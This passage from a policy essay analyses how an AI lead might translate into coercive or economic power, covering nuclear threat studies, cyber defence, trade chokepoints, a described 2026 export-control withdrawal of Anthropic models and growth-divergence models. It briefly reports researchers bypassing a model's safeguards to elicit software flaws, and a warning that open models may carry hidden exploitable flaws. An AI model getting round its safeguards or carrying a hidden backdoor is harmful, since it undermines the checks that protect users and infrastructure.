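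In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) examined 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one country made a demand of another and threatened force if it refused. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. The 1991 ultimatum to Iraq does not count as a success, because Iraq refused to leave Kuwait and the United States and its allies had to fight.

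In Sechser and Fuhrmann's study of coercive threats, challengers with nuclear weapons got what they demanded 20% of the time, compared with 32% for those without. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16%. After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, they found no statistically reliable difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. The failed nuclear challenges include American demands that North Korea release the spy ship *Pueblo* in 1968 and that Iran release its hostages in 1979.

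Sechser and Fuhrmann found that, on one measure, nuclear powers made easier demands than other challengers. Territory or leadership was at stake in 51% of their demands, compared with 72% of the others. This weakens the possible objection that nuclear powers' threats fail because they pick harder fights. Sechser and Fuhrmann attribute the failures to the weapons themselves. A nuclear bomb can't free hostages or capture a city intact, and using one would bring such a backlash that few targets believe the threat.

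In *Why nuclear superiority matters for compellence* (Good Authority, 2014), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and two colleagues reach a different conclusion from the same data. They agree that nuclear weapons do not make each threat more likely to succeed, but show that nuclear powers make many more threats.

| Threats since 1945 | Nuclear-armed challengers | Other challengers |
|---|---|---|
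| Successes and attempts | 10 of 49 | 16 of 69 |
| Attempts | 1 per 1,000 opportunities | 1 per 16,000 opportunities |
| Successes | 1 per 5,000 opportunities | 1 per 69,000 opportunities |

Both findings matter because the payoff from coercion depends on the number of threats that succeed as well as the success rate. But it is hard to tell why nuclear powers threaten others so often. Most of them also have strong conventional forces and interests far from home, and they might have made many of the same threats without nuclear weapons. Kroenig and colleagues reply that no nuclear power in the data ever tried to compel a country with a larger arsenal. But the Soviet Union was the only country with a larger arsenal than the United States, and only in the later Cold War, so this is weak evidence about what the weapons added.

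Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that in crises between nuclear-armed states, the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reanalysed the data, which covered 26 disputes, each counted once for each side. After they corrected a coding error and allowed for the small sample, the result was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. A secure second-strike capability was more consistently associated with winning, though they warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases.

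Later work has not settled the dispute. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, take a middle position. They find that nuclear threats succeed 30% of the time, and that a country able to do much more damage than its rival has an advantage in some crises. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, use declassified records of crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, to argue that leaders found nuclear superiority irrelevant at best and dangerous at worst.

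This record gives a nuclear-armed rival some reason for confidence, but it is a weaker guide to AI than to nuclear weapons, because Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation depends on nuclear weapons being indiscriminate and almost unusable. A leader with very good AI might be able to shut down one port for a week, deny responsibility and then do it again. That threat would be easier to believe than a nuclear one because the leader would lose little by carrying it out.

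### Attacks too small for a nuclear reply

No government is likely to risk nuclear war over a day without electricity, because a small stake in the auction justifies only a small bid. Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* lists recent attacks on countries that have nuclear weapons or that most observers believe have them. Ukraine has struck targets deep inside Russia, Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities, and India and Pakistan attacked each other across their border in May 2025. An AI leader could do a lot of damage with attacks too small to justify risking nuclear war, and the rival has to rely much more on its own defences against them.

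Ukraine's electricity grid shows what such defences can achieve. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut off about 225,000 customers, and engineers restored the power within hours by operating switches manually. In April 2022, weeks after the full-scale invasion, Russian hackers planted new software designed to shut down substations. Ukraine's computer emergency team and the security company ESET found it in time. A Ukrainian official said the attack could have left about two million people without power.

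Russian hackers still caused an outage that October, during a wave of missile strikes. Over the following years, missiles and drones damaged the grid far more than hackers did. Good cyber defence had made one method of attack less useful, but Russia had others. A rival that estimates *d* from its computer security alone will overestimate its protection.

AI makes it easier to find the software flaws that such attacks use, which helps defenders if they find the flaws first. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws, so they could fix important software before attackers had comparable tools. The American clearinghouse described earlier has a similar purpose.

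Some of these repairs also protect the rival, because Chinese and American companies use much of the same software, but they don't help systems that only the rival uses. If the rival's best models are seven months behind, flaws in those systems that only the leader's models can find may remain unrepaired for about that long, plus the time it takes to install repairs. Manual controls and spare equipment are useful during this period because they work even against an attack nobody anticipated.

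Fearon expects a leap in offensive cyber capability to bring a leap in defence, so the effect is unclear once both sides have the new capabilities. Before then, a leader that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the rival's military communications would have a large advantage, at least for a while, though Fearon is unsure whether this is realistic. If both sides can penetrate each other's systems, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which might discourage them from starting one.

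Discussing attacks on AI projects in the same collection, Karl Mueller notes that covert sabotage is as hard to punish as an anonymous cyberattack. Guards, spare parts and dispersed facilities do not depend on punishment, but they are expensive to provide everywhere, so a rival would have to decide which failures it could accept.

Subversion is harder to block. A government can stockpile spare transformers, but it has no obvious way to replace lost public trust. Fearon thinks AI propaganda is more likely to deepen distrust and division than to make most people believe the same thing. This could badly harm the rival without giving the leader much. Division may make a country less able to resist the leader's demands, but it may also make the government less able to carry them out.

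The leader could also use force to take a small piece of territory. *Threading the Needle (2025)* argues that a nuclear power can sometimes coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory. The coercer has to win while holding back enough to avoid nuclear escalation, and this restraint makes winning harder. The target can make such coercion harder still by adopting a nuclear posture that threatens early escalation.

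AI-guided weapons might help the leader win such a fight. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But Fearon guesses that AGI will favour defenders on land once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. The risk is greatest while only the attacker has the new weapons.

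### States without nuclear protection

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and many also have no ally that would use nuclear weapons to defend them. The comparison with the Conquistadors fits these countries better than it fits China or the United States. An AI leader could attack them without first finding any nuclear-armed submarines, and they could not respond by raising the risk of nuclear war.

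The low success rate of nuclear threats is less reassuring for an AI leader's rivals than it seems, because a leader whose threat fails can still get what it wants by force. Of the 49 threats that nuclear powers made after 1945, 42 were against countries without nuclear weapons, and most failed. But several of the failures led to invasions. Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, refused to leave power in 1989, and American troops removed him. The Taliban refused to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders in 2001 and lost control of Afghanistan within months.

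Winter-Levy points out that the United States was technologically far superior to the Taliban and still lost after two decades of trying to impose its political preferences. A country that cannot keep an invader out may still be able to make occupation too difficult to sustain. AI could make occupation easier, for example by making surveillance cheaper, so past insurgencies may be a poor guide to how long this protection will last.

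An alliance with a nuclear power helps, but Preble and Ruiz note that a promise to avenge an attack on an ally is harder to believe than a promise to avenge an attack on one's own country. It is doubtful, for instance, whether the United States would risk Honolulu for Taipei. The doubt is greatest for small attacks, which an ally might prefer to overlook. Still, Pimpale observes that treaties such as NATO's complicate a disarming strike, since the attacker may have to deal with several countries' forces at once.

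Countries outside such alliances must rely mostly on defensive denial. They can scatter and hide their missiles, keep spare communications and prepare to run essential services by hand. Ukraine, which has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally bound by treaty to fight for it, did many of these things and used drones to slow Russia's advance, but Russia still seized a large part of the country's territory.

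## What if the rival depends on the leader's models, chips or markets?

A leader can hurt a country that buys its AI by refusing to sell, without using hackers or troops. Suppose the rival's hospitals use the leader's models to read scans. If the leader ends their access, scans go unread the next day. Even trade that looks harmless therefore lets the leader threaten to cut the rival off.

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) distinguishes two ways in which trade adds to a country's power. The *supply effect* is the benefit of having more and better goods, which make a country richer and, Hirschman stressed, stronger in war. The *influence effect* comes from any government's ability to stop trade at its own border, which gives a partner that would suffer from the closure a reason to keep that government happy. A country can depend on another's market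 as well as on its goods. In the late 1930s Bulgaria sold more than half of its exports to Germany but supplied only a tiny share of Germany's imports, so a break would have hurt Bulgarian farmers badly and had little effect on Germany.

If the leader had signed an unbreakable contract to keep trading on the usual terms, it would still earn money from its exports, so the supply effect is positional to the extent that it makes the leader richer relative to the rival. But the leader could no longer extract a concession by threatening to stop trading, so the influence effect is coercive.

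A refusal to sell is harder to classify when the seller makes no demand. Input denial, such as the American limits on chip exports, is an example. Any gap it opened would disappear under the imaginary contract, but we don't usually think that a seller harms every customer it turns away. It seems reasonable to call a cut-off coercive if it takes away something the other side already relied on, and to be less sure if the other side never had it.

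Wealth does not guarantee a country much influence of this kind. *When global trade is about more than money* (Harvard Gazette, 2025) describes a test of Hirschman's theory in which the economists David Yang and Ernest Liu measured how much power countries could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They found that China had outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States had less than the size of its economy would suggest. But a measure based on trade may miss the power that comes from controlling a network.

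### Watching a hub and closing it

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, examine networks in which a few hubs handle most of the traffic. One example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. Each bank that joins makes the service more attractive to the next, and eventually it makes little sense to leave unless everyone else leaves too. Businesses build such hubs for efficiency and profit, but they also create a tool for any government with authority over the hubs.

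A government that controls a hub in a network can see what passes through it, which is called the "panopticon effect", and can cut others off from it, which is called the "chokepoint effect". When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, it could penalise foreign companies that had no presence in America, largely because of its own importance to the world's financial network.

A government can use its authority over a hub only if its domestic laws and institutions let it. In 2019 Farrell and Newman judged that the United States could watch internet traffic but had no institutions for demanding that other countries be cut off.

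Both effects can apply to a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer receives every question and can stop answering. Anthropic, for example, required customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could detect misuse. A foreign ministry using the model would therefore leave a month of its questions with a company subject to American law.

AI models fit Farrell and Newman's theory less well than payment networks do. The theory excludes commodities that have many suppliers and need no network, and a company can often change models without waiting for anyone else to change. America has a chokepoint because the best models all come from companies under its jurisdiction. A foreign customer that buys from two of these companies is protected if one goes bankrupt, but not if the American government orders both to stop supplying it.

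### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government used this power in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It had also given a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to defend software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

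Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers. Its other models stayed available. China probably lost little, because Anthropic did not offer its models there. Most foreigners who had come to rely on the company were in countries friendly to the United States.

The order was a letter informing Anthropic that it needed a licence to export the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to access to them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Export law had supplied the kind of institution that Farrell and Newman found missing for the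 internet. That institution may not be secure, because the law has not settled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

The government's stated reason was security. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the letter warned of use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Withdrawing Fable 5 would therefore not have kept that ability from China.

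On 26 June the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* that the permission covered their foreign employees. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new safety filter, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic and the government were still discussing when more of the company's domestic and international partners could have Mythos 5.

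There is no sign that the United States demanded anything from foreign governments in return for restoring access, so it probably gained nothing through coercion. But those governments had seen how quickly it could cut them off. Henna Virkkunen, a senior European Commission official, said the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty" and urged the EU to reduce its dependence quickly (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Austria wanted the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). Hosting Anthropic's servers in Europe would not have been enough to protect access, because the order applied to foreign users wherever they were.

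The withdrawal was a clumsy form of pressure because it also hurt American users. A leader will be reluctant to punish someone else if it has to switch off its own economy's best models to do so. The list of 26 June suggests that a more selective cut-off is possible. A cut-off that spared the leader's own companies would do less damage at home and so be easier to threaten.

Mythos 5 was also a defensive tool. If a country relies on the leader's models to find flaws in its power grid, the leader can take away part of the country's protection during a dispute. The share of harm that its defences prevent, *d* in the earlier formula, would then depend partly on the leader's goodwill.

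### Chips and minerals

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, but in December 2025 it approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, according to The News International's *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. The article also quotes a US congressional commission's finding that open models let China innovate close to the frontier despite having far too few chips. A report by the House Select Committee on China finds that the restrictions did not stop Chinese AI development but pushed companies such as DeepSeek towards models that need less computing power.

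But the committee also argues that China could not have a competitive AI industry without Western supplies. It lists imported chipmaking equipment and memory, restricted chips rented in third-country data centres, and capabilities copied from American models. The committee has an interest in tighter controls, and "could not" may be too strong. Still, China has found it much easier to produce a model close to America's best than to replace the chips that models run on.

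China has a chokepoint of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* points out that Nvidia dominates the market for advanced chips but relies on China for critical minerals. In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earth elements, and some Western carmakers had to pause production for lack of magnets. China announced much broader controls that October. Within weeks the two governments agreed a truce. China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies.

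It is hard to say how much of this China won with minerals, since each side was making several threats. But the episode shows that a country behind in AI can coerce the leader. A country doesn't need a lead in AI to control a mineral refinery, and a leader that is building data centres quickly may need the refinery's output more than ever.

### Substitution as a defence

The useful defence against a supplier cutting off a rival is *substitution*, which means having something else to use. A firewall doesn't help in this case. Substitution is a form of defensive denial because it reduces what the threat of a cutoff can achieve.

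Suppose the rival's companies earn 10 a month from work that needs the leader's models. After a cut-off they take six months to move to a substitute, which then does the work 90% as well. Over two years they lose 60 during the move and 18 afterwards, or 78 in total. If they had already tested the substitute and could move in half a month, they would lose about 29, which is 63% less. With a perfect substitute that still took six months to install, they would lose 60, so in this example being ready to switch matters more than the quality of the substitute.

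The right kind of substitute depends on what the leader can withhold.

| What the supplier withholds | What the customer still has | Possible substitutes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Nothing | A domestic model, a supplier in another country, or downloaded weights | The substitute may be months behind |
| Chips | Chips already installed | A stockpile or domestic chips | Stockpiled chips become outdated, and factories take years to build |
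| Minerals | Stocks already in the country | A larger stockpile, other mines and refineries | New refineries are slow and expensive to build |
| New versions of an open model | The version already downloaded | Another open model | The old version does not improve |

An open model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it, and the developer cannot take it back. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, argues that a leader's leverage depends on how far widely available models trail its own. If the gap is small, a country that loses access to the leader's models can switch to an open one and lose little. The leverage would grow if an intelligence explosion widened the gap, or if open models became so dangerous that even China stopped releasing them.

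Building a domestic model is much more expensive. CFR cites an estimate that private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, doubts that middle-sized powers could ever catch up if advanced models keep needing enormous amounts of energy, computing power and capital. A country that trains its own model could still depend on foreign chips to run it.

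Leicht suggests that dependent countries should make themselves so important to a great power's supply chains that cutting them off would do that power too much harm. The Netherlands, for example, is home to the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, but most countries control nothing comparable. This strategy is closer to deterrence by punishment than to denial, because a country that uses it remains vulnerable to being cut off.

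A rival's defences can reduce the leader's positional payoffs. If the rival replaces the leader's models with its own, the leader loses sales as well as influence. Keeping its own models only as a backup has less effect, because the rival can keep buying from the leader until a dispute begins. The rival may well prefer a backup, since giving up better and cheaper models would make its economy poorer.

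Using a chokepoint also encourages other countries to escape it. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with AI companies, foreign partners may distrust American technology and adopt it more slowly. Virkkunen's call for independence after the June order fits this prediction, though funding independence is harder than calling for it. Farrell and Newman expect established networks to resist change in the short to medium term, which gives the leader some time to use its influence before customers can leave.

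### American companies and Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, warned that American businesses were becoming dependent on Chinese open models. Their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), calls open release "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". It compares the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars.

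IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, according to the investigation, Chinese models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one.

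The comparison with Huawei seems too strong for models that companies have already downloaded. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where China cannot switch them off. The committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. So far the main economic benefit has also gone to the American companies, which got useful models for free.

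China would have more influence if its developers began to charge for new versions or stopped publishing them. Companies that had built their products around Chinese models would then have to pay, switch or let their systems fall behind. The report argues that the developers have already started trying to make money from their position. It also warns that the models may behave in ways ordinary tests miss. A hidden flaw that China could exploit would be closer to sabotage than to a trade threat, and hosting the weights on an American server would not remove it.

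The committees want American developers to produce open models that can compete on price and performance. According to the report, they do not yet do so. Congress was already considering a bill to promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Without a good alternative, a ban on Chinese models would immediately make American companies pay more for AI or use worse models, even though China might never try to exploit their dependence.

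## Can a leader's economy pull away whatever its rival defends?

A rival that has hidden its missiles, hardened its power grid and lined up other suppliers of AI has left the leader with few ways to threaten it. But if the leader's economy grows faster for long enough, the rival may still end up with a tiny share of world output without ever being attacked.

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that a country that outgrew everyone else might gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for world domination, without any aggression or breach of international norms. Davidson calls the argument speculative and sets aside the chance that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

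### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes, so an economy eight times the size of its neighbour's will still be eight times the size a century later.

Davidson thinks AGI could change this if it can do physical as well as mental work. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, because people take about two decades to grow up. With AGI, it could use the extra output to build more computers and robots, which would produce still more output. That loop alone might make growth fast but not accelerating. Growth would keep speeding up if the larger AI workforce also did more research that made each generation of robots better or cheaper.

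Davidson illustrates accelerating growth with this equation:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

If a country's growth rate is *k* × *Y*, where *Y* is its current output and *k* is a constant, an economy that is twice as large grows at twice the rate. A country that starts with output *Y*₀ then produces *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*) after *t* years. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and the rival with 40, and *k* is 0.001. After 10 years the leader produces 60 / (1 − 0.6), or 150, and the rival produces 40 / (1 − 0.4), or about 67.

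| Years | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio | Leader's growth rate | Rival's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 6% | 4% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 | 15% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 60% | 10% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 13.5 | 150% | 11% |

Eight months later the leader's output would be infinite, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe a period of acceleration before energy, materials or the limits of technology slow growth down.

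The rival in this example is speeding up too. It reaches 60 units after eight years and four months, and from then on it follows the leader's path with that constant delay. The ratio still grows because the leader achieves more and more during the delay. Davidson gives a similar case. At 3% growth, a country with an economy 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large.

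By the same reasoning, a lead of a few months in AI makes a large difference to relative wealth only if economies start to double very quickly. If the rival's economy follows the leader's path *L* years behind, and output doubles every *D* years, the leader's economy is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as large. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average. If that whole delay carried over to the economy, the leader's economy would be less than 2% larger at 3% annual growth, 50% larger if output doubled every year, and 128 times as large if output doubled every month.

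### Trading partners and missing parts

The equation gives different growth rates depending on where we draw the borders. In the example above, two separate economies of 30 units each grow at 3%, but a single economy of 60 grows at 6%. Davidson accepts that the right answer depends on trade, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries that produce the rest formed a trading bloc, they would outgrow the United States.

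A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away on its own. Davidson thinks an AI lead could get the United States past that threshold. If US output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, roughly as Britain's share of the world economy did between 1500 and 1900, the country would produce about 70% of the total. But Britain took four centuries and started from 1%, so its rise is little evidence of what a country that starts with a quarter of world output could do.

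An alliance might not have to wait, because on Davidson's rounded figures the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output. The bloc would lose this narrow majority if Japan preferred to keep trading with everyone, since its share would then be 46.5%.

No country makes everything it needs. The United States can't make advanced chips without Dutch machines, and if it stopped trading with the Netherlands, it would have to rediscover much of what the machines' maker knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A leader with 60% of world output would keep that share, and if its economy was doubling every year, it would return to its previous output in about 19 months. It might avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually, or by threatening to withdraw in order to get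 better terms.

This reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose the leader's output falls from 60 to 20 because it can't get enough minerals or machine parts, while everyone else's falls from 40 to 20. The leader no longer has a majority, so according to the equation the two sides stop diverging. The leader would have to know which shortages would hurt it most before it stopped trading, but it might find out only when they began.

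### How quickly others could copy

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that technology spreads to competitors. Inventing a technology is usually harder than copying it, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century. Even publishing a result can help competitors. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer, it released a graph of how performance rose with computing power. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build.

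Diffusion also gives less reason to expect a country's growth to depend on its own size. If a larger economy grows faster because it does more research, a smaller one that can use the same discoveries gets much of the benefit without doing the research.

The leader's own companies would probably spread its technology abroad. AI can design robots, but building them takes factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies could earn a great deal by working with German manufacturers, for instance. Those manufacturers might then build the first advanced robots in Germany, and the robots would build more there. If several American companies competed for the work, the German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. An American monopoly could keep more of it, though Germany could still tax what the factories produced.

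To pull away, the leader's government would have to forbid many of these sales, making the country poorer than it could have been to gain a larger share of the total. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and expects many Americans to dislike impoverishing friendly democracies. Such restrictions would be more likely if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government, or if the United States and its allies extended their limits on chip exports to keep authoritarian countries behind.

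Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. This would be a form of input denial, since the leader would be withholding its models and machines. To respond, the rival would need engineers who can copy the leader's products and trading partners who will sell to it, and well-protected power stations would not help it much.

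Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Davidson that diffusion would be much weaker. Suppose AI makes the leader's research 100 times faster. People elsewhere who want to copy a new product still have to buy it, take it apart, understand it and set up production. If that takes six months, the leader has made 50 years of progress at the old speed, and the copy is obsolete. Spies would also learn less, because fewer humans would know anything worth stealing.

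Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too. A researcher who starts with a finished product has more clues than its inventor had, so AI should speed up copying at least as much as inventing. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true if both sides had equally good AI, but thought that AI six months behind the leader's would be far slower while software was advancing rapidly. Davidson conceded that this was plausible, but pointed out that others would get comparable AI once software progress slowed. They could still catch up if the leader needed many more years to build its robots and factories.

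So they disagree mainly about how fast physical equipment could multiply. Davidson considers an extreme case in which one company has $1 trillion of equipment and a nine-month monopoly on advanced AI, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of equipment. To overtake the rest of the world in that time, the company's equipment would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion of equipment when its monopoly ended, although faster progress in software would improve its chances.

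Kokotajlo's argument seems strongest for software that the leader keeps on its own servers. It is weaker for machines, because the leader has to build them somewhere and buy minerals and parts from people who can ask for a share of the gains. If equipment doubles about once a year, a six-month lead is probably too short for a country to outgrow everyone else.

### Precedent and resources in space

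People might refuse to join a winning bloc for fear that other members would later leave them behind. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson doesn't think this worry would stop everyone. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, and a single country wouldn't face the problem, because its government could stop one region from abandoning the rest.

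Even a successful leader might lose its advantage once it reached the limits of technology, because its growth would slow and other countries could catch up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that collected most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined.

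It is unclear whether a leader could take more than its share of the resources in space, and Davidson leaves the question open. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of them, which would make its lead permanent but no larger. If the first country to arrive could take almost everything, a modest lead could become an overwhelming one. Other countries would have good reason to object before that happened.

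Such a gain would be positional if the leader merely got there first. If the leader shot down the rival's spacecraft, or threatened to, the gain would be coercive, and defences on the spacecraft or at their launch sites could reduce it.

### A model in which a lead can grow or fade

Davidson's equation assumes that size speeds up growth, so we can't use it to work out when an early lead would disappear. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a model for RAND in which a lead can either grow or disappear. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a rival. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, the deployment gap is how much more widely the leader uses it, and the hardware gap is how much more computing equipment the leader has to run it on.

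The gaps can widen one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the income from that use pays for more hardware. But gaps tend to close as the rival copies the technology, adopts it and builds its own data centres.

The simplest version applies once the leader's initial head start is over, if both sides have enough hardware and investment responds quickly to new opportunities. If Δ*x* is the technology gap and Δ*z* the deployment gap, then

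change in Δ*x* per year = λx Δ*x* + β Δ*z*

change in Δ*z* per year = ρ Δ*x* + λz Δ*z*

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two sides are equal. β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how strongly better technology encourages wider use. λx and λz describe how each gap would change if the other were zero. A negative λx means copying shrinks the technology gap, and a positive one means the gap drives its own growth, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

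When λx and λz are both negative, the gaps grow without limit if

βρ > λxλz

For the lead to grow, the product of the two reinforcing effects, β and ρ, must exceed the product of the two fading effects, λx and λz. Suppose that each gap would shrink by 20% a year on its own, so λx and λz are both −0.2. If β and ρ are 0.1, then βρ is 0.01 and λxλz is 0.04, and the lead fades. If β and ρ are 0.3, then βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows. In the second case, a leader that began 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would start with an income 21% higher than the rival's. Twenty years later, its income would be more than four times the rival's, even though the rival had been copying throughout.

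When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use its AI more widely until it has more chips and data centres, which limits its lead at first. But its higher income lets it buy more of them, so it can use more AI, learn more and earn still more. If μ measures how strongly an income gap widens the hardware gap, and λh how a hardware gap changes on its own, the condition for the leader to pull away becomes βμ > λx(λh + μ). When this holds, the shortage protects the leader, because the rival can't afford to keep up. When hardware is plentiful, slow investment delays the divergence but can't prevent it.

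Sytsma calls this kind of self-reinforcing lead a decisive economic advantage, and stresses that it differs from the ability to coerce. Nobody in the model attacks or threatens anyone. The gap is a purely positional gain, and the model includes no way for defences such as a firewall or a spare transformer to affect it.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of β, ρ and the other parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted three, six, 12 or 24 months, depending on the run.

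The lead eventually faded in about 20% to 24% of runs, whatever the length of the head start. The leader's income reached 100 times the rival's within 20 years in another 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow investment, and in 62% with a 24-month head start and fast investment. A leader that started level with its rival would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to get that far ahead. In the remaining runs the gap was also growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

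An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Almost all the others depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware. Only two of the 4,000 runs reached that gap through the loop between technology and deployment alone, because wider use of AI usually led to a shortage of hardware. In Sytsma's shorter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

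The simulations produced many intelligence explosions largely because of the range chosen for λx, so it would be a mistake to read these shares as probabilities. Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made 62.5% of the draws positive. Any positive λx satisfies the condition for divergence, because λz is always negative and the product λxλz is therefore below zero.

The top of the range comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader. These assumptions give 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. If only a tenth of the extra speed stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give 0.21, and about 41% of draws would be positive instead of 62.5%.

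Other ranges favour divergence too. Sytsma drew β and ρ from zero to one because nobody has evidence on either. Their product therefore averages 0.25, while the model's fading rates keep λxλz below about 0.11. The head starts could also be large. At the top of the range, two years would put the leader's technology about sevenfold ahead before any feedback.

Roughly 2,500 runs must have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or about 78%, reached the 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 with a negative λx, 82 did, or about 5%. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that a technology lead would feed on itself (a positive λx) would get about 13% overall from these figures, far below the 39% to 62% in the results. That figure would still depend on all the other ranges and on the assumption that AI can replace human labour completely.

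The model also leaves out trade in goods and services, and countries other than the two competitors. It assumes a constant rate of copying, even though a rival that is further behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if copying sped up as the gap widened, the gap might become very large and then stop growing. The simulations are therefore better evidence about which mechanisms could produce a lasting lead than about how likely such a lead is.

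### Slowing the leader instead of defending

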